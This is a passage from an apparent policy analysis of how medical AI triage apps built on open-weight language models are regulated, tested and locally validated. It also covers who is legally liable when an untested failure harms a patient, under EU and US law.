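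The lack of clinical testing is easier to understand because UpDoc's dosing rules are fixed and the FDA had already cleared similar software. The conversation service can still cause harm if it records a glucose reading of 210 as 120. The FDA says it received evidence of comprehensive testing, so its reviewers may have seen error rates that are not public. C could not justify a lack of clinical testing in the same way if its own model decides how urgently a patient needs care.

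Neither Innolitics' list nor the UpDoc record identifies a product built on downloaded weights, so C can't learn from them what the FDA would expect of one. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. If the tags also included the model's name and version, hospitals could find every affected product when someone discovers a fault in that model.

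### Planning for changes

Frozen weights simplify change control, because C can rerun an old test years later and attribute any difference in the results to another part of the app. C will still need to change prompts, guidelines and filters, and the amount of retesting should depend on what each change could affect.

| Change | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|
| New screen layout | Whether patients still notice and understand the advice |
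| Updated guideline in the document collection | Questions on that subject and all emergency cases |
| New prompt, filter or temperature | All benchmark and adversarial tests |
| New or compressed weights | All of these tests, and probably further clinical confirmation |

In the United States, C also needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. C does not need a new clearance for changes covered by an approved predetermined change control plan, as long as it follows the plan's tests and limits. Selling a device with a significant change outside the plan is unlawful without a new clearance.

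UpDoc's plan shows how narrow such permission can be. It covers default settings, new insulin products, added dosing options, interface changes and new ways to enter data. The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories but lists only these five. Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the fixed dosing logic. The published description does not mention replacing the language model.

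C could ask for similar permission to update guidelines or add languages. Permission to replace the weights would be more valuable but much harder to get, because C cannot describe in advance how an unreleased model will behave. C could instead commit to replacing the weights only if the new version meets every original pass mark in every patient group, on cases C has not used before. This would fit the FDA's idea of treating pre-release tests as a baseline for later versions. Each replacement would need new cases, so C should write or collect more than its first release requires.

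### Whether monitoring can replace earlier evidence

The FDA is still considering whether monitoring after release could justify "greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The agency mentions three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance.

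Innolitics, which favours the exchange, also argues that a maker has to pay for studies before it earns anything from the product, which can bankrupt a small company, but can pay for monitoring out of sales. It adds that the FDA would end up with more evidence in total. Both arguments have some merit, although Innolitics' clients would benefit from the exchange.

Because the weights are frozen, C's version can stay the same for years, which weakens the objection that early studies cover only one version. Changes in patients and guidelines are a reason to add monitoring rather than to test less before release.

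Monitoring is also slow to find rare failures. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 monthly conversations go wrong, and clinicians review a random 500 each month. In the first month, they would have only a 39% chance of seeing any of the 100 failures. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about 3,000 conversations, as many as a test before release must complete without a failure to rule out the same failure rate with 95% confidence. Conversations with real patients are better evidence, but those patients would already have acted on the advice.

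The Paragon Health Institute (2025) proposes focusing AI-specific surveillance on devices that have both unpredictable output and a real prospect of causing harm. C's app has both features, so it would be a priority for monitoring. The same features make it a poor candidate for lighter testing before release.

The case for delaying some evidence about benefits is stronger. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. The FDA's TEMPO pilot goes further and lets selected makers of digital products for chronic conditions supply them before authorisation while collecting data on how they perform. Before release, C should find out how often its app misses a heart attack, but it could reasonably wait until afterwards to measure whether the app reduces unnecessary hospital visits.

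C has less room for such an exchange in Europe. A notified body can require a specific follow-up study or restrict a device to certain patients, but the manufacturer still needs sufficient clinical evidence before it gets a certificate. C could benefit from such a restriction, for example by releasing the app only for adults at first and adding children once it has tested enough cases.

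## What hospitals and clinics must check

Company C's tests cover only the patients it could recruit and the test cases it thought to write. Hospital D's patients may be older, speak other languages or live further from an emergency department, and D is best placed to check whether C's results hold for them. D's legal duties depend on where the app came from. If D buys C's finished app, C is the manufacturer and D mainly has to use the app as instructed. If D downloads B's weights and builds its own app, there is no outside manufacturer, and the app goes untested unless D tests it.

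### When the hospital buys a finished product

The AI Act calls D a deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk;
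- report serious incidents;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months.

None of these duties requires D to test the app before the first patient uses it. The oversight duty is hard to apply to an app that people use at home, because no clinician is there when they read the advice. D could meet it by having nurses review a sample of conversations every day and giving them the power to switch the app off.

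These duties start on the same dates as C's high-risk duties, with the same exception for products already on the market. If the app counts as emergency triage, a public hospital must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before use, but D can do this assessment on paper.

The table compares Article 26 with the other main rules and guidance.

| Source | What it asks of D | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
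| AI Act, Article 26 | Oversight, monitoring, logs | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU data protection law | An assessment of privacy risks before large-scale use of health data | Yes |
| US rule on patient care decision support tools | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | Yes, for providers that receive federal health funding |
| US device reporting rules | Reports of deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | Yes, for hospitals but not doctors' offices |
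| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Local validation, bias assessment, monitoring, staff training | No |
| NHS England standard DCB0160 | A clinical risk assessment and safety case before use | Yes, for NHS care in England |

The non-discrimination rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act comes closest to a testing duty in American law. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. This is simple for a formula that lists race among its inputs. A language model has no separate field for race, but a patient may mention any of these characteristics, and the model may respond to a name or a turn of phrase. The hospital can find out whether such details affect the model's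 answers only by changing them in a test case and comparing the results. The rule doesn't expressly require that test, and the department has said that what counts as reasonable depends partly on a provider's size and resources.

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested an AI tool and to check its performance locally. It is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

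D can also take on C's duties by accident, because the European rules on changing a product's purpose or substantially modifying it apply to buyers too. This could happen if D replaced the app's weights with a compressed version to save on hardware, or offered parents of small children an app that C had tested only on adults.

### How many hospitals test

The best figures come from an annual survey of American hospitals and cover predictive AI, such as software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2024.

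| Check | Hospitals that did it for at least a few models | For most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Most of the remaining hospitals answered "don't know" (15% for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring) rather than reporting that they skipped the check. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, so in those hospitals it may be hard for anyone to find out what was tested. About half of the hospitals responded, and nobody verified the answers.

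Consistent testing is less common than the separate figures suggest. Using the same survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on their own patients' data for most or all of their models. Another 32.6% did none of the three that consistently, and 28.2% of this group were already using generative AI.

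The share of hospitals that checked most or all models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. But Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023 hospitals were less likely to evaluate models locally if they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers it quotes suggest that hospitals may wrongly see administrative tools as lower risk.

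There are no comparable figures for generative AI, which has spread quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025 and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The 2024 survey had counted only tools built into the electronic health record, and use of those tools rose from 31.5% to 61% in 2025. Experience with predictive models may not prepare a hospital to test a chatbot. A hospital can use data it already has to compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but a clinician has to read a chatbot's advice to judge it.

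Responsibility can be as divided within a hospital as it is between companies. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four groups. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends three layers: the staff who use a tool, a risk team that monitors it, and internal auditors who verify the results. This arrangement works only if D also names one person who can stop a launch.

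Hospitals, especially small ones, are also short of money for these checks. Advisory Board (2025) describes a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders in which 80% said that vendors' AI claims were hard to verify without formal governance. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety, and small hospitals only 2.3%.

### A minimum local test for Hospital D

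D should get C's test report, confirm that it is buying the version C tested, and check whether the app performs about as well on D's own patients. D does not need to repeat all of C's work. The numbers below are suggestions, since no regulator has set any.

| Part of the test | What D does | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Takes 100 cases from its records; a nurse plays each patient and answers the app's questions | Three or more missed emergencies |
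| Ordinary complaints | Does the same with 100 cases that were not urgent | More than 15 patients sent to the emergency department |
| Patient groups | Repeats 30 cases with a different sex, name or language | A change in urgency that clinicians cannot justify |
| Local details | Checks phone numbers, opening hours, handover to nurses, and what patients see if the app fails | Any error that D has not fixed |

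The limit of three missed emergencies distinguishes a low miss rate from a high one reasonably well. An app that misses 1% of D's emergencies has about an 8% chance of failing the test, while one that misses 5% has an 88% chance. The test would not reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%, so D still needs C's larger study. One or two misses should not automatically stop the launch, but clinicians should review each one, because missing a stroke with textbook symptoms matters more than missing a borderline case.

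D should take the cases from consecutive visits, use the patients' own words when it has them, and not show the cases to C. At ten minutes each, the 200 main cases take about 33 hours of a nurse's time, plus the time clinicians need to judge the answers.

After that, D could offer the app at a single clinic. A nurse would read each of the first 500 conversations on the day it took place and phone any patient whose advice looked insufficiently urgent. If one conversation in 20 concerns an emergency, this would cover only about 25 real emergencies, but it would show how patients use the app and whether they follow its advice. D should repeat the 200 cases whenever C changes the model or prompt.

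### When the hospital builds its own tool

In Richwine and colleagues' survey, 29% of the hospitals that used generative AI had developed some of it themselves. The researchers think that most self-developed AI consists of changes to commercial models, such as new prompts, and they do not report how many hospitals use open-weight models. Some projects go beyond such changes. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from a team that includes staff of Alberta Health Services, a Canadian public health system.

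A hospital that builds its own triage app on an open-weight model needs to run all the tests expected of a product developer, as well as its own local test. If it fine-tunes the model, it also needs to repeat the safety tests expected of a company that fine-tunes one. The law does not always require a hospital to do all this.

#### In-house devices in Europe

Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses only within the institution from most of the rules, including review by a notified body. The hospital must meet all of these conditions:

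- it does not transfer the device to another legal entity;
- it makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system;
- it justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance;
- it documents the design, the manufacturing process, the performance data and the intended purpose, and gives the authorities information on request;
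- it publishes a declaration that identifies the device and states that it meets the safety requirements;
- it reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.

The exemption does not cover industrial-scale manufacture, and the safety and performance requirements of Annex I still apply. The main difference from C's position is that nobody outside the hospital has to check the evidence before patients use the app.

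The third condition becomes harder to meet once C sells a certified app. D could argue that C's app does not work in a language many of D's patients speak, but it could not rely only on its own version being cheaper. It is also doubtful whether an app on patients' phones is used "only within" the hospital. A tool for D's own triage nurses would fit the exemption better. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would relax some of these conditions, but it is not yet law.

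Under the AI Act, D would be the provider of its own system, because an organisation that puts a system into service for its own use counts as a provider. The system might still avoid high-risk status as a medical device, since no notified body assesses it. But if it is for emergency triage, it would be high-risk under Annex III, and D would have to carry out the provider's tests. D could then certify its own compliance.

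#### Making a device or practising medicine in the United States

The FDA regulates devices and leaves the regulation of doctors to the states. Under the agency's policy on device software, licensed practitioners who create software solely for their own practice are not manufacturers. In the FDA's example, a doctor builds a heart-recording app and gives it to patients, and colleagues in the same group practice also give it to theirs. The doctor becomes a manufacturer only by promoting the app for general use by other physicians.

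The policy does not settle whether a hospital company with a software team counts as a practitioner. D would have a stronger case if its own doctors designed and supervised the tool for their own patients, and a weaker one if it licensed the tool to other hospitals or offered it to people who had never been its patients. If D built a tool for clinicians that met the four criteria for decision support, whether D was a practitioner would not matter, because the tool would not be a device.

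Some companies also describe their products as medical practice. Doctronic, a start-up, uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah without a clinician's input, in a project the state approved. The company says this is the practice of medicine and therefore exempt from FDA authority. That claim did not seem "entirely right" to the journalist Aguilar (2026), in *When is an AI doctor a medical device?*. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) notes that the FDA had not acted against Doctronic and attributes this largely to the agency's lack of authority over medical practice. But the FDA can have other reasons for not acting, so its inaction does not show that the company is right.

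### Gropper's argument that an open assistant is not a device

Adrian Gropper, a physician who develops an open-source medical assistant called MAIA, argues that such an assistant can be medical practice rather than a device. *The Patient Control Imperative*, a post from the MAIA project, describes MAIA as "a published methodology" with open weights, whose reasoning independent experts can verify. The post argues that a doctor who adopts MAIA is practising medicine informed by peer-reviewed literature, and that the 21st Century Cures Act prohibits the FDA from regulating medical decision support.

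This argument is partly sound. A surgeon who follows a technique from a journal does not become a manufacturer, and the journal has not sold a device. A doctor who built an assistant from a published description and used it only with their own patients would have a good claim to the FDA's exemption for practitioners. A March 2025 ruling also lends some support. A federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated tests designed and run by a single laboratory as devices, partly because it saw the tests as professional services rather than products.

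The claim about the Cures Act is wrong as stated, because the Act's exclusion does not cover recommendations to patients. The MAIA project publishes a method, but it also supplies working software through temporary hosted accounts that people can use with their own records. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that the FDA can look beyond a maker's description of its product, so calling the software a methodology would not settle its status.

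Doctors' involvement does not necessarily exempt a product from FDA regulation. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a clinic's stem cell mixture was a drug, although the clinic argued that its doctors were practising medicine. UpDoc's diabetes software, which the FDA cleared as a device, is a closer example. McGuireWoods describes it as a platform on which clinicians deploy AI agents for their patients. But UpDoc is a company with a commercial product, so its clearance does not show that a doctor's own tool would need clearance.

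The legal argument is weakest as a claim about safety. Open weights let outsiders run tests, but nobody can work out a model's reasoning by reading its billions of weights. Peer reviewers usually judge the written paper without running the software. Even a careful paper covers only one version of a model with one prompt, and a hospital that changes either is no longer using what the reviewers approved. Publication could make testing easier if the paper included the exact weights, prompts and test cases, so that each hospital could repeat the tests. If the legal argument succeeded without requiring papers to include these materials, device law would require no test before use, and patients would have to rely on the doctor's professional duties.

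### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals have adopted open-weight models quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first Chinese hospital deployed a DeepSeek model three weeks later, on 10 February, according to *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*. Shen reports in *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* that at least 300 hospitals had done so by early March. The newsletter China Innovation Watch, a weaker source, later put the number above 700.

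Many of the leading hospitals run the model on their own computers. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which runs the full version with 671 billion parameters, and the PLA General Hospital, where data must stay on site. These hospitals hold the weights, so they can test the model as often as they like.

There is little public evidence that Chinese hospitals tested the DeepSeek models they deployed. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments in 48 of them. It then reviewed 27 studies of DeepSeek in medicine, none of which assessed a model deployed by one of these hospitals. The hospitals may have run private tests, and other studies have appeared since the search ended in June 2025. But a review by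 Zhang et al. (2026) found the evidence on DeepSeek in medicine to be mostly low-quality and based on simulations. Shen describes a paper in which Chinese researchers warned of "substantial clinical risk" from relying too heavily on such models.

The 2021 guidance from China's device regulator treats AI software as a device if it analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that processes other information, such as patients' complaints or the conclusions of test reports, is generally not a device. A text-only triage assistant could therefore avoid device review in China, although it would be a device in Europe. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a tool that only hospital staff use. Rules on online medical care forbid AI from replacing a doctor or generating prescriptions automatically, but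 they do not specify how a hospital should test a model.

### What a small clinic can do

A clinic with four doctors and no technical staff can now afford to run an open model. Nahm, Yin and colleagues estimate in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* that a suitable workstation costs about $2,000 to $3,500, roughly as much as two years of cloud subscriptions for such a practice. Their comparison leaves out the cost of testing. Some of their memory figures look too low. They list DeepSeek V3.2 among models that need 20 to 30 gigabytes, apparently counting only the parameters that are active for each token. The computer has to store all of the model's more than 600 billion parameters, which take up over 300 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A clinic that bought hardware based on the lower figure would have to use a smaller model, which would have different test results.

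A small clinic should use only authorised products for advice that patients act on alone, because it cannot run the tests that a home-built triage app needs. It could reasonably use an open model to draft letters or notes, provided that a doctor checks every draft against the record before anyone relies on it.

Since the FDA's changes of January 2026, a clinic should not assume that the agency has reviewed a tool. Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded to those changes by calling for more safety research in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. The clinic can ask the vendor which version it tested, on which patients and with what results, and reject the product if the answers are vague. It should then try the tool on about 30 of its own cases, including some where the right answer is "call an ambulance". This test can catch only gross faults, because 30 correct answers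 would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

If ten clinics use the same weights, prompt and settings, each can test 30 different cases and share the results, for a total of 300. Open weights make this easier because every clinic can keep an identical copy. The combined result is no longer valid for any clinic that updates the model or edits the prompt, so the group needs one person to decide when to change the shared version and arrange the next round of tests.

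## Who is liable when an untested failure harms a patient

Device law and the AI Act do not require any company to run certain tests. If a patient is injured by a failure that one of those tests would have caught, liability law decides who pays. In both the EU and the United States, Company C is the easiest party to sue over its triage app, because it offers the finished product under its own name. In the EU, whether Companies A and B also pay depends largely on whether they released their models commercially. In the United States, it depends more on what they knew, what they promised and whether they helped to build the app. Hospital D usually pays only for its own carelessness.

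### One patient and three causes

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells the app that he has felt pressure in his chest since lunch and is sweating. The app advises him to rest and phone his doctor in the morning. He is having a heart attack, which permanently damages his heart before he reaches hospital the next day. His losses come to 600,000 euros or dollars.

C kept the exact weights, so an expert can look for the cause by swapping parts of the app. The expert writes 100 versions of the man's messages and counts how often each configuration advises emergency care.

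| Configuration | Correct advice | Misses | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's original model with a plain prompt | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| B's fine-tuned model with the same prompt | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| C's complete app | 40 | 60 | 30 |

On these figures, A's model accounts for a sixth of the misses, B's fine-tuning for a third and C's prompt for half. The split is rough because the parts can interact. If C's prompt added only 5 misses when combined with A's original model, most of the 30 would come from the combination of the prompt and the fine-tuning. A court might also give more weight to how careless each company was than to the counts. None of the three tested cases of chest pain, though any of them could have found its part of the fault by doing so.

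In both legal systems, the man must also show that the delay made his injury worse, since a heart attack does some damage even when treated promptly.

### The new European rules

EU law makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The original rules date from 1985, and lawyers long disputed whether they covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them and treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and does not allow countries to cap compensation.

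The directive applies to products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added 9 December itself, which the originally published text had excluded. The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market before that date.

Whether the old or new rules apply to a product depends on when that product was released. If C launches its app in 2027 on weights that A released in 2025, A can argue that the old rules govern the weights. It is unclear whether a new download of an old model counts as a new product. If C launched the app earlier and then replaced the model, C has a weaker argument for the old rules, because a substantially modified product counts as new.

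C might also argue that its app gave the man information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new directive also excludes information, including the content of files such as e-books. But C's app processes a patient's symptoms and produces an answer, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's words. The directive lists AI systems as software, so C's argument would probably fail.

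### Whether one wrong answer makes the app defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An app can therefore be defective despite thorough testing, or safe without any. Judges consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and what its users need. They also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A triage app is similar because its main purpose is to warn people when they are in danger.

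C could reply that no triage service catches every emergency. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a court would have to decide what to compare the app with, such as telephone nurses or other apps. This argument could protect C if the app had missed a heart attack with vague, unusual symptoms. It is unlikely to help here, because the man described classic symptoms and the app gave the wrong advice for 60 of 100 versions of his messages.

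A notice telling users to call an ambulance if in doubt would not protect C from liability either. The European Union states in the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

If A later releases a model that handles chest pain correctly, that does not by itself prove the old weights were defective. However, C stays responsible for safety updates within its control. If C knew about the fault and kept the old weights, it could not defend itself by saying it had launched the app years earlier.

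### What the patient has to prove in Europe

The man has to prove that the app was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He cannot see C's prompt or test results, but under Article 9 he can ask the court for them once he has shown that his claim is plausible. C must then disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require C to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

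The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. To get A's test results under the directive, the man would have to sue A as well, though national law may offer another route.

Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect or a causal link in several situations.

| What happens | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| C fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose | The app was defective |
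| The man shows that C broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The app was defective |
| The man shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use injured him | The app was defective |
| The app was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, for example, and the man shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The point that he could not fully prove |

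C can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, because the man does not have to explain how the model works to show that proof would be too difficult.

Device law requires C to validate its app. If it is proven that C did not, the court could presume under these rules that the app is defective. The same presumption is unlikely to apply to A, because A has no legal duty to test its model on medical questions.

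Article 9 could discourage A from testing, because A may have to hand over any results that show a weakness with chest pain. This incentive is limited, though, because A's liability does not depend on what it knew, and the man's expert can test the open weights without A's help.

### When A and B are liable for their parts

Under Article 8, the man can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the maker of the finished product. A component can be any item, tangible or intangible, so a file of weights qualifies even if a court doubts that it is software. If several companies are liable for the same damage, he can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others under national law.

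A's best defence is that its weights were not defective. If A presented the model as a general writing tool and warned against medical use, people may not be entitled to expect it to recognise a heart attack. The man would argue that medical use was foreseeable, since the public already asks general models about symptoms. A also has a defence for faults that come from the design of C's app, which should cover the 30 misses caused by C's prompt.

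Company A could not escape liability by showing that it didn't know about the fault. A company has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made a defect impossible for anyone to discover, but testing on an ordinary set of chest pain cases would have revealed this one.

B is in a weaker position than A because it trained its model for medicine. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law has no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and changes or increases the risk. B's medical training could meet this test even though the training used only a tiny fraction of the computation that would make B a model provider under the AI Act.

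A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect concerns a part of the product that it did not change. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder to apply to fine-tuning, which can alter behaviour throughout a model. B's best evidence would be a comparison of its model with the original. If both gave the same wrong answer to the man's exact messages, B could argue that it had inherited the fault, but it would still have to explain the other 20 misses.

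### Whether a free release is a commercial activity

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". A is a company, but it gave its weights away, so there are arguments both for and against applying the exclusion to A.

A first has to show that its release is free and open-source software. The recitals describe this as software with openly shared source code that anyone can use, modify and redistribute. A published its weights, but the release may not meet this description if A kept its training code private or if the licence restricts certain uses. A would gain little by arguing that weights are not software, because the exclusion covers only software and the weights could still count as a component, which can be any item.

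The harder question is whether A acted commercially. Supplying software in exchange for money or personal data is commercial, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial by itself. The rules also normally exclude software supplied by non-profit organisations. A can argue that it took neither money nor data and that the exclusion exists to protect this kind of sharing.

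However, the directive defines supply on the market to include products that a business provides free of charge, and its recitals give the example of products in a sponsoring campaign. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service is doing something similar. The Bundestag document explaining Germany's bill repeats the tests of price and personal data, but does not discuss a company that profits indirectly from a free release.

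| Release | Does the exclusion probably apply? |
|---|---|
| A university group publishes a research model under an open licence | Yes |
| A non-profit publishes a model and sells nothing connected to it | Yes |
| A company publishes a model but has no related product or service | Contested |
| A company publishes a model and sells hosted access to it or support for it | Probably not |
| A company supplies a model in exchange for personal data that it uses for advertising | No |

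The purpose of the rules favours holding most commercial laboratories liable, since they usually release models to support a business. But A could argue that the wording "developed or supplied" protects a model that a company developed commercially but supplied for free. No court has decided this. A release can qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption and still be commercial under the directive, because that exemption allows optional paid support.

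If the exclusion protects A, C pays for the defects in A's weights as well as those in its own product. The European Union explains in the recitals that a company which builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product can be liable for that software's defects, while the software's developer is not. The table shows how this could divide the man's €600,000 if courts follow the expert's split and C pays any share it cannot recover.

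| Situation | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both liable | €100,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Only A's release was non-commercial | €0 | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Both releases were non-commercial | €0 | €0 | €600,000 |
| Both are liable, but C agreed not to recover money from B | €100,000 | €0 | €500,000 |

The last row reflects a special rule for small software companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. These companies can agree with a product maker that the maker will not seek a contribution from them. B could put this term in its licence, but a court would have to decide whether C agreed to it by downloading the model.

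Even if the exclusion applies, the man can bring a fault-based claim under national law. In Germany, he would have to show that A breached a duty of care and was at fault. That is harder than proving a claim under the directive, particularly if A warned users not to rely on the model for medical advice.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that no government bill had reached Austria's parliament by 4 December.

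A patient generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive. If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, the patient would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The patient might also have a claim against the state for its delay.

Countries normally cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient, but some differences will remain. Reed Smith notes that Finland will keep manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that makes it easier to show that proof is too difficult, which could help patients there but may conflict with the directive.

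In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient suing D for poor supervision, or a non-commercial developer for carelessness, therefore has to rely on national rules of evidence.

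### Negligence and product defects in the United States

State law mostly governs liability for injuries in the United States, and the details vary by state. The man could make several claims against C in one lawsuit.

| Claim | What he has to show | How it applies to C |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | C failed to take reasonable care, and this caused his injury | C released a triage app without testing it on chest pain |
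| Design defect | In many states, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | Fixed rules could have sent anyone with chest pressure and sweating to emergency care |
| Failure to warn | C gave inadequate warnings about a foreseeable risk | C did not tell D or patients how often the app missed heart attacks |

Some courts decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose testing how a product handles chest pain costs $50,000 and has an 80% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause one injury with $600,000 in damages. The expected saving is $480,000, so skipping the test looks careless.

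C could not excuse itself just by showing that its competitors also skip the test. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held the owners responsible for not having working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few tug companies supplied them. The judge reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The man could claim that B was negligent because it released a medical model without repeating the safety tests. A claim against A would be harder to make. He could argue that A should have foreseen medical use, but A could answer that it cannot test for every possible product and that C was responsible for testing this one. Neither A nor B could avoid a negligence claim merely because its model was free, since negligence does not require a sale.

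Strict liability for a defective product usually applies only to commercial suppliers, so whether a supplier is commercial matters here much as it does under the European exclusion. A company that gives away a product to promote its business can count as a commercial supplier, while a volunteer usually does not.

Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. C's app resembles both the guide and the charts, because it gives advice in words that patients use as a tool.

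### When a component supplier is liable

American courts have a separate rule for companies that make parts. They often follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a component supplier is liable for an injury in either of two situations:

- the component was defective in itself, and the defect caused the injury;
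- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury.

The rule protects a company, such as a battery maker, whose sound, general-purpose part ends up in somebody else's badly designed product.

A took no part in designing C's app, so the man would have to show that A's weights were themselves defective. That is difficult if A offered them for general use, because a model can be adequate for drafting emails and still fail at triage. He could more easily show that B's model was defective, since B trained it to answer medical questions. B could also lose the rule's protection if it helped C write the triage prompt or design the safety checks.

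Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998, after makers of raw materials began to leave the implant market for fear of lawsuits. The act shields many companies that supply materials or parts for implants, but it does not cover a language model in a phone app.

### The Garcia case

The most important American ruling so far on a supplier of AI technology came from a case about a companion chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to simulated people. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

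The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) to proceed. At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so it did not decide whether any defendant had caused the death.

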